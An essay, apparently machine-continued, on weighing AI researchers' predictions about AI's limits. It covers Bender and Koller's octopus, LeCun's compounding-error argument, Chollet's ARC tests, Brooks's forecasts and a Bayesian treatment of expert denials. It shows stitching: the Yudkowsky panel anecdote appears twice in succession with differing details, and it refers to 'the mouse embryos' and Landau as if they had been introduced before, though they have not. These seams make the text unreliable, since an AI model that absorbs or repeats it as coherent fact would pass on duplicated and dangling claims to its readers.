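The linguists Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of a language, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the link between form and what the speaker wants to get across, which is usually something outside language. By their argument, more text would not help a model learn this link, because text contains only the form.

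Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to imitate B well enough to chat with A. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

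Part of this is true by definition. If meaning is a link to things outside text, a system trained only on text hasn't learned it, however fluent its output. But Bender and Koller also predicted behaviour. They wrote that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and they tried some tests on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its responses to the bear prompt included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. When given "Three plus five equals" to complete, it produced seven, six, ten and five, and one completion turned into a story. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

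The prediction about arithmetic was already false when they presented the paper that July. At the end of May 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a pure language model by their definition, which got essentially every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples. It got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, so it had not fully learned to add, but it could add three and five. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

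Bender and Koller reasoned that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. This step of their argument is mistaken because a short rule can also produce infinitely many correct replies. A model that has to predict the answers to millions of sums does better by learning to add than by memorising each answer.

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on English text and a set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought it could not say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies that models trained separately on text and on images arrange concepts in similar patterns, so a simple linear transformation can match one pattern to the other. This suggests that text contains more information about the visible world than the octopus story implies. It doesn't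 fully answer the argument, because researchers usually fit such a transformation using some matched words and pictures, which Bender and Koller's imagined model did not have.

They also considered the possibility that models trained only on separate texts in two languages could learn to translate as well as models trained on translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict them, but might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can respond to any success by saying that the task did not require understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the octopus test has the same severe drawbacks as Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) traces the dispute to the word "understanding". Text is enough if the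 word means knowing how concepts relate to one another, but a system also needs motor skills if it means being able to act in the world.

Bender and Koller limited their octopus argument to systems that learn from form alone, a narrower scope than many readers assume. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the octopus to stand for GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2, but developers also trained GPT-4 and Claude 3 on images and on people's ratings of their answers. The success of those two models therefore doesn't refute the strict argument, and GPT-3 is the fairer test.

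### An object on a table

Yann LeCun gave a simpler example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

This prediction is unusually bold because it covers every future model of the kind, and a single success refutes it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer the question. The example was famous by then, so the answer may have been in its training data. But later models also handle variations with other objects and surfaces, and can add that the object is left behind if the surface is jerked sharply enough.

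A language model can learn facts that nobody states. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes down that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but people often write about waiters carrying trays, cups sliding off dashboards and conjurors whipping away tablecloths, and a model can infer the rule from those descriptions. He had compared training on text to an old project that tried to give computers common sense by writing out facts one at a time, but that project needed somebody to state each fact.

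In the interview, he claimed more broadly that text contains too little information about the world to make a machine intelligent. The example's failure weakens that claim but does not disprove it.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument dates from a debate at New York University in March 2023. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. LeCun's posts, copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, call $e$ the probability that any token leaves the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

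$$(1-e)^n.$$

Training can make $e$ smaller, he wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". With $e$ = 0.01 and $n$ = 1,000,

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one chance in 23,000. Now suppose that the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors. The rate of errors that survive falls to 0.0001, and

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

The model is exactly as careless as before, so the result depends almost entirely on whether it can correct itself.

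Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Dropping the last one changes the shape of the curve. Let a model leave the right track with probability $a$ at each step, and return to it with probability $r$ whenever it is off. In the long run departures and returns balance, so the probability $P$ of being on track satisfies

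$$aP = r(1-P), \quad\text{which gives}\quad P = \frac{r}{a+r}.$$

With $a$ = 0.01 and $r$ = 0.1, $P$ is 0.91, however long the answer is.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and Dong (2025) question the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They report that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If only 50 to 100 tokens in a thousand carry the 1% risk of error, the chance of a correct answer is between 37% and 61%, even if the model corrects none of its errors.

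*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends a version of LeCun's conclusion, but it assumes the disputed point, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. It proposes measuring errors in code by counting failed tests, yet a program can replace a faulty function further down and pass. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. He still told a seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land.

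### Long tasks that models have finished

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and the system made every one correctly. It queried a language model several times for each move and chose the answer by vote.

Suppose that each answer is wrong 0.2% of the time and the system accepts a move once it leads by three votes. Even if all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about

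$$\left(\frac{0.002}{0.998}\right)^3 \approx 8 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Over the whole puzzle, this gives about a 99% chance of no mistakes. Without voting, the chance would be around $10^{-912}$. Voting depends on the independence of errors that seems so damaging in LeCun's formula, because votes don't help if every copy of the model makes the same mistake. The puzzle is also easy in one respect, since a simple known rule determines each move.

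In August 2026, a team of Claude agents did a harder task, translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean so that a computer could check it. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the duration as about eleven days, and the company puts the agents' output at about six billion tokens. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that kept track of them.

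If the agents had had one attempt at each of the 29,500 theorems and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the probability of proving them all would have been $0.99^{29500}$, or about $10^{-129}$. This probability shrinks exponentially with the number of theorems. But Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the agents can try again. Even if only one attempt in ten works, they need about 295,000 attempts on average. The cost of those attempts grows only in proportion to the number of theorems, and a company can afford it.

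This refutes the claim that autoregressive models can't complete long tasks correctly, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that no program can check. For example, no program can reliably detect a mistake in the third paragraph of a consultant's report, and an unnoticed error can invalidate everything that depends on it.

Results on software tasks show how LeCun's formula could be roughly right in such cases without language models being doomed. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as in LeCun's formula, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon should then be about a third as long, because $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. The model fitted the data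 fairly well.

By METR's estimates, however, the half-life grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. LeCun accepted that training could reduce $e$, but did not allow for such a large reduction in three years. The latest figures are rough because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. That would be even worse for LeCun's formula, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the evidence cannot establish it. A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall during a task even if it is constant within each one. For example, an agent that fails 1% of the time per minute on half of all tasks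 and 10% per minute on the other half would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, that would imply 6% for hour-long tasks, but the agent would complete 27%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao finds some evidence in METR's older data against a constant or falling failure rate, but this evidence depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. The newer data are less clear.

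### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

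When Chollet helped launch a prize for the test in June 2024, he argued that language models store and reapply patterns but cannot put together a new solution on the spot, and that making them larger would not change this. He thought a successful system would combine deep learning with a search through possible programs.

The table shows the results for the three versions of the test. The later figures come from Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and results that Zvi reported in November 2026.

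| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 0%; GPT-4o, 5% | o3 preview, 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models, under 1% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% (November 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on it with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

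Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and suggested that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as his ideal system would search through programs. OpenAI's staff described their reasoning models as language models trained with reinforcement learning. Both descriptions can be true. The network still predicts one token at a time, so Chollet's prediction was wrong if it meant that no language model would solve ARC. But he was right that more pretraining alone would not be enough. GPT-4.5, which was larger and better pretrained than GPT-4o and did no long reasoning, scored only about 10% on the first version of ARC.

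Chollet deserves credit for saying what was missing, as Landau did for nuclear energy. In December 2024 he also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the second version of the test, and it scored 3%. This was a good forecast about o3, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to language models in general, which had nearly solved the test within two years.

### Brooks's dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the few critics to put dates on his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

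Several predictions have held up well. Brooks predicted that before 2023 no laboratory would demonstrate a conversational program that kept track of long-term context and avoided obvious repetition. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so he was wrong by about a month at most. He also predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, before 2026, or sell an affordable one before 2035. Nobody had done either when he published his scorecard on 1 January 2026. In it he predicted that the hands of robots in ordinary use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

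Brooks's prediction about taxis looks more doubtful. He expected no driverless service in a major American city to offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Brooks points out that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so whether he was wrong depends on how much help a car can have and still count as driverless.

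A "no earlier than" prediction is also hard to get wrong, because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an almost perfect record by now. Brooks's scorecard is impressive because many of his dates were close enough to be risky, and he chose them when carmakers were promising far more.

### Dishwashers, freelance work and research

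LeCun's examples about the physical world have held up better than his example of the table. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records his 2024 complaint that AI systems could pass the bar exam but could not learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can "in one shot". In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher on its own. One demonstration in one kitchen does not show that the robot would work in any home, but it does weaken LeCun's claim that AI cannot do the chore. His claim about learning still holds, because the robot needed far more training than a child does.

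The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best test of general claims that AI can't do work on a computer. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next models in its table. The claim that AI can't do most freelance projects was still true then, but it was much less useful to clients than it had been in October 2025.

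Epoch AI gave six recent models research tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet no model met the standard on a single task. Both sides can quote this result, since the 82% average suggests that a model can nearly do the job and the lack of passes suggests that it can't. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings, so a person still had to check their work, as Lean did for the proof of Fermat's theorem. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

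### Which system, which tools, which test

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both feel vindicated by the same results, usually because it was unclear which systems the original prediction covered. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 but wrote about "any pure LM", and newspapers turned claims like that into claims about "AI". Readers of *Perceptrons* had similarly extended its proofs, which covered one type of network, to other networks. As with the mouse embryos, extending a failure to later models requires a separate reason why training, scale or a different method could not help.

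People also disagree about whether a language model should be allowed to use tools. When Claude agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a critic can fairly say that this doesn't show what a language model can do by itself. But Lean had existed for more than a decade without anyone completing that proof in it, so the agents evidently contributed a great deal. Someone who wants to know whether AI will take over a job should allow any tools an employer could provide, while a scientist studying what next-token prediction can learn should allow none.

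Critics also often propose a new test once a model passes the old one. This is reasonable if they first record that their earlier prediction was wrong. Chollet did this openly, and said that the exercise should continue until nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Without such a record, a critic who has been wrong repeatedly can appear to have made one prediction that has not yet failed.

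LeCun's dishwasher remark could become a forecast that avoids these problems:

> I give a 30% probability that before 1 January 2030 a robot will clear a table set for four and load the dishwasher in at least 18 of 20 homes it has never entered. It may use any software but no remote human help, has 30 minutes in each home, and may break at most one item across all 20 homes. An independent testing organisation must choose the homes and publish the results. If nobody has run such a test by then, the forecast is void.

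The last sentence stops a sceptic from winning just because no one checked. The forecast doesn't cover learning "in one shot", because a company could pass this test by training its robot on a million dishwashers. That needs a separate question, in which the testers could choose an unfamiliar chore after the company has handed over the robot, and demonstrate it once. On the dishwasher question, a sceptic who says 5% will get a Brier score of 0.90 if the robot passes and 0.0025 if it fails. An enthusiast who says 60% will get 0.16 if it passes and 0.36 if it fails.

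## How much weight a researcher's statement deserves

Researchers rarely word their doubts as precisely as the dishwasher forecast. A listener usually hears something like "that won't happen in the next ten years" and has to decide how far to change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

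The likelihood ratio for a denial is the chance that experts would say "no" if the capability were not coming, divided by the chance that they would say "no" if it were coming.

Suppose a listener gives AI a 30% chance of gaining some capability within ten years, so the odds against it are 7 to 3. Experts then say "no". If experts say this about 90% of the capabilities that fail to arrive and 70% of those that do arrive, the new odds against are

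$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{90}{70} = 3,$$

or 3 to 1, and the chance falls only to 25%. If experts wrongly deny just 20% of the capabilities that arrive, the ratio is 90/20, the odds against rise to 10.5 to 1, and the chance falls to about 9%. The table shows the same sums for a hundred capabilities like this one.

| | Experts deny 70% of what arrives | Experts deny 20% of what arrives |
|---|---|---|
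| Denials among the 30 that arrive | 21 | 6 |
| Denials among the 70 that do not | 63 | 63 |
| Share of denied capabilities that arrive | 21 of 84 (25%) | 6 of 69 (9%) |

Experts correctly dismiss 63 hopeless ideas in both columns, so we can't tell from a long list of bad ideas they rejected which column we are in. We need to know how often they reject ideas that work, and most of the argument about trusting experts is about that rate.

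When experts deny nearly everything, their "yes" is more informative than their "no". In the 70% column, they say "yes" to 30% of the developments that arrive and 10% of those that don't. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely for a development that arrives, and hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 30% to 56%.

### Discounting "impossible"

Clarke's first law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Clarke based the law on Rutherford's mistake and argued that too much knowledge can "clog the wheels of imagination". He was not entirely serious, since he defined "elderly" in physics and mathematics as over thirty.

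Clarke's better argument concerns the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which reveals what a star contains from its light, soon proved him wrong. Clarke argued that nobody can foresee inventions like the spectroscope, so nobody knows enough to say "never" with confidence. Szilard likewise objected in 1933 that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent, according to The New York Review of Books.

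Taken literally, though, the law is much too strong. If "impossible" meant "very probably possible", hearing it should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that something is possible from 30% to perhaps 90%. That takes a likelihood ratio of 21, so experts would have to be 21 times as likely to call something impossible when it is possible as when it isn't. A more sensible version of the law is that "impossible" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so hearing it should barely change the listener's estimate.

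Isaac Asimov, a science fiction writer and friend of Clarke's, accepted the law but added an exception in February 1977. His corollary, as given in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, is that when the public rallies "with great fervour and emotion" round an idea that distinguished elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. *Asimov's Corollary* (2025), a blog post by an admirer, quotes his reason, that people believe what comforts them, and applies the corollary to the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

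Asimov was right that public fervour is poor evidence, because people get excited about comforting ideas whether or not they are true. But his corollary would have failed in the case that inspired Clarke's law. Newspapers were excited about atomic power in 1933 and Rutherford denounced the idea, so anyone following Asimov would have sided with Rutherford. A scientist's denial deserves as much weight as the evidence behind it, and scientists had tested the claim about vaccines directly.

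In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for discounting AI researchers' claims about the limits of AI in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He was responding to a group of AI researchers who had written in a report that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell pointed out that they gave no evidence for this, and asked what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that they were defending their field against what they saw as attacks. Human Journey's *Human Compatible* quotes Russell's book of the same name: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

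One objection to Russell and Clarke's advice is that some denials deserve full belief. Someone who discounted them all would have to take every inventor of a perpetual motion machine seriously. Russell and Clarke can answer that they object to claims about what people will manage to invent, whereas Carnot's limit on engines is about heat. This answer is sound, but it narrows their advice a good deal. Russell's argument about atoms also shows only that superhuman AI is possible, and does not address the report's separate claim about whether such AI is on the horizon.

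### Would experts say the same thing either way?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a researcher's claim that something is "decades away" is almost no evidence of when it will happen. He wrote that researchers judge distance by whether they can see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before it. He added that the typical researcher knows less than the person who makes the breakthrough, and that researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. After asking around, he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. If he is right, experts are equally likely to say a capability is decades away whether it is near or far, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

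Yudkowsky's historical examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939. Both are famous failures, so they can't establish how often experts make such mistakes. Fermi also changed his mind within about two months, when experiments detected neutrons, more than three years before the Chicago pile ran. Yudkowsky accepts that people inside the leading project see a breakthrough coming, so his claim is about everyone else.

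The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gives a rough estimate of 1.3 for the likelihood ratio of the panel's "unlikely". With only 32 milestones, the usual 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 2.4, or up to 3.6 under the stricter grading. Both ranges include Yudkowsky's ratio of 1 and exclude 4.5, the ratio if experts denied only 20% of what arrives. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one advance can produce several milestones. For machine learning, the assumption that experts deny 70% of what arrives and 90% of what doesn't therefore looks much closer to the truth than 20% and 90%.

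Yudkowsky's claim that researchers say the same thing whether an event is near or far is still wrong in its strict form. In 2016, researchers estimated that AI would succeed at the Putnam mathematics contest in 35 years. In 2022, they estimated five years, and AI succeeded in 2025. Both estimates were too long, but the thirty-year cut shows that researchers noticed success was getting closer, even though they underestimated how close it was.

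Repeating the same estimate every year isn't always a mistake, either. Suppose a discovery has a 5% chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. The average wait is then always twenty years, so a perfect forecaster would say "about twenty years" right up to the end. The chance that it arrives within ten years is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A listener who takes "about twenty years" to mean that the next ten are safe has misunderstood the forecast.

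Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60% at the time.

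Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name a task they were confident AI could not do within two years. They were silent at first, then offered two answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future had no worked-out model behind it, and the silence does suggest that. But both answers were correct. One was that AI would not do well on Winograd schemas, and language models reached about 90% on them only in 2019, after the two years were over. The researchers could name limits that held once somebody asked for a specific task and a date.

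Even if Yudkowsky's claim were exactly right, it would not show that anything is near, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the listener's 30% estimate at 30%. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, noting that people also called powered flight decades away when it really was. To raise the estimate, the listener needs other evidence, such as a trend line or a working prototype. A public denial might occasionally be weak evidence that a technology is near, because scientists seldom deny what nobody is attempting, but enthusiasts with no evidence provoke denials too.

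### Following the majority

A listener who can't check the arguments could believe what most experts believe. People who quote surveys of researchers are often recommending this. For instance, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) cites the finding that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The best argument for following the majority is that weak evidence adds up. One expert with a ratio of 90/70 lowers the listener's estimate only from 30% to 25%. Ten such experts who reach the same conclusion independently have a combined ratio of $(90/70)^{10}$, or about 12, which lowers the estimate to 3%.

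"Independently" is the difficult part. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out what a second opinion adds. Let $H$ be the claim that the capability is not coming, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts saying so. Then

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

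If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the last fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. This is obviously true of a guru's followers, but Goldman shows it also holds for someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Even if ten people like this agree, the listener's estimate stays at 25%.

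Machine learning researchers' opinions are partly independent of one another. They run their own experiments, but they read the same papers and use the same tools, so they are likely to overlook the same things. A survey of 2,000 researchers therefore deserves more weight than one opinion but far less than 2,000 independent ones.

Drawing on psychological studies, Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. That claim is too sweeping for technology. Specialists have beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, and AI specialists beat superforecasters at predicting AI benchmark results in 2022. His argument is stronger for long-range judgments in fields where experts get little feedback.

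The majority must also have answered the question the listener is asking. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. Lowering a 30% estimate that far would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 400, and no survey in which a quarter of experts disagree could supply that. The surveyed experts also doubted one route to AGI without saying when AGI would arrive.

Bouchard has other reasons, including the poor results of early attempts to use AI at work, and argues that any new approach would need more than seven years to mature. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that large language models went from being the subject of a paper or two in 2018 to solving Olympiad mathematics problems seven years later. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI. Both are right, so Byrnes's example shows only that seven years is long enough for enormous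 surprises. One has already affected Bouchard's case, because Bouchard pointed out in the October 2025 post that language models had never made a novel scientific discovery, and about a year later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Listening only to people with a record

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues would give less weight to a researcher's status and more to the measured accuracy of the researcher's past predictions. By this standard, a famous scientist's claim that something will never happen deserves little attention if it has no date by which it can be scored, because the scientist risks little by making it.

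The philosopher Goldman reaches a similar view. He thinks past performance may be the best evidence an outsider can get, because outsiders can often check a prediction they could not have made. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens.

A good record helps only if the new question resembles the old ones. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours makes this point about superforecasters, whose skill at predicting current events over short periods may not extend to unprecedented technology. It finds weaknesses in every other group too. Company leaders see new models first but want to raise money, and published researchers understand the technology but have given inconsistent answers. 80,000 Hours therefore gives some weight to all of them, which is reasonable when nobody has a long record on the question, but it doesn't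 say how much weight each group should get.

Counting only scored forecasts would also exclude Carnot's limit, which has no date and has never received a Brier score. Tetlock's school can reply that Carnot's personal record doesn't matter because others can check his argument, and that scores are for judgments that come without such an argument. But most researchers who appear in the news have made hardly any forecasts that could be scored, so a listener who insists on a record will usually have too little to judge them by.

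### Refusing to use the number

Sometimes a probability may be too poorly supported to use at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the premise that if a government restricts its citizens' freedom because of a forecast, it must explain the forecast to people who doubt it.

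They see three ways to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. The first is to count similar cases, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that data on the harm AI does today would be of little help, because the worry is about future systems.

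Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't make such estimates reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but it would take about a trillion forecasts to show this with confidence using the Brier score.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. Their two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough for the difference in skill to matter, so luck affects the scores more than skill does. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore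 identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks in general. They would not show that the same person exaggerates the risk from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar cases still stands.

A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens claims that the risk is low as well as claims that it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, yet they think nobody can measure that risk. They defend their position by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A researcher who declares the danger negligible has no similar cases or theory to rely on either.

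Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover most of researchers' predictions about AI. They welcome forecasts of milestones, which can reveal who forecasts well, and object only that the milestones easiest to score may not matter much. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined human intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

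### Questions that change the weight

Each of these positions suits a different kind of statement, so they conflict less than they seem to. A listener can tell which kind they have heard by asking five questions.

1. Does the claim rest on a tested law or on known methods? A claim that follows from the conservation of energy deserves nearly complete belief. If it rests on the best current equipment, it describes the present.
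2. Would it survive a new method? It helps to ask the speaker which discovery would change their mind. Landau could answer this about nuclear energy in 1934. Someone who can't name one may only be saying "I see no way".
3. Is it dated? "Not in the next two years" can fail, so the speaker has a reason to think before saying it. An undated "never" can't embarrass anyone for a long time.
4. What is the speaker's record on questions like this one? Prizes for research don't answer that.
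5. What does the speaker gain by saying it?

The last question can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Suppose both groups studied equally good drugs and the non-profit reports were right. Even if the company reports praised every good drug, they must also have praised 87% of the bad ones to reach 95% favourable overall. The likelihood ratio of a favourable company report is then at most 1/0.87, or 1.15. An unfavourable one would be strong evidence, because the sponsor had every reason to want a different result. (Companies may also have paid mainly for studies of their best drugs, in which case the bias was smaller.)

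AI researchers can have motives for either optimism or pessimism. Optimism attracts investors and recruits. Pessimism about language models helps someone who is raising money for an alternative. It also makes a researcher look sober, at little risk if the prediction can't be proved wrong for thirty years. A motive makes the speaker likely to say something whether or not it is true, so the statement is weaker evidence, though not necessarily false. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as a company head's admission that the company's own method has stalled, deserves extra weight.

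Sutskever's remark in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued is a good test case. Bouchard cites it as evidence that scaling is losing momentum. The remark was based on experience with the methods of the time and a shortage of text, not on a law of nature, so it would no longer hold if a new method worked. Sutskever expected other methods to continue the progress, but he gave no date. His record on the subject was good, since he had backed scaling early, when many researchers doubted it. But he had also just founded a company that needed a better method than scaling.

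How much weight Sutskever's remark deserved depends on what a listener wanted to learn from it. He had worked inside OpenAI until that year and was well placed to know whether its pretraining runs were disappointing. If he had an 80% chance of saying so when they were and a 10% chance when they weren't, a listener who had thought disappointing runs 50% likely should have raised that estimate to 89%. His remark was weaker evidence about whether AI as a whole would improve more slowly over the next two years, because that depended on methods still in development. If he had a 60% chance of making the remark before a slowdown and a 50% chance otherwise, the listener should have raised a 50% estimate of a slowdown only to 55%. These probabilities are guesses, but they fit the outcomes. Pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stopped improving, and the abilities of its models then grew faster than before.

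### Acting on a small chance

Deciding what to believe does not settle what to do. Suppose that preparing for an event costs $C$, that the event would cause a loss of $L$, and that preparation would prevent a share $r$ of the loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

Suppose a company could spend $1 million preparing for a new AI capability that would otherwise cost it $20 million. If preparing would prevent half of that loss, it is worth the money when the capability has more than a 10% chance of arriving. The company should prepare if it trusts experts who put the chance at 25%, but not if it trusts experts who put it at 9%. If the loss would be $50 million, the threshold drops to 4%, and the company should prepare whichever of these experts it trusts.

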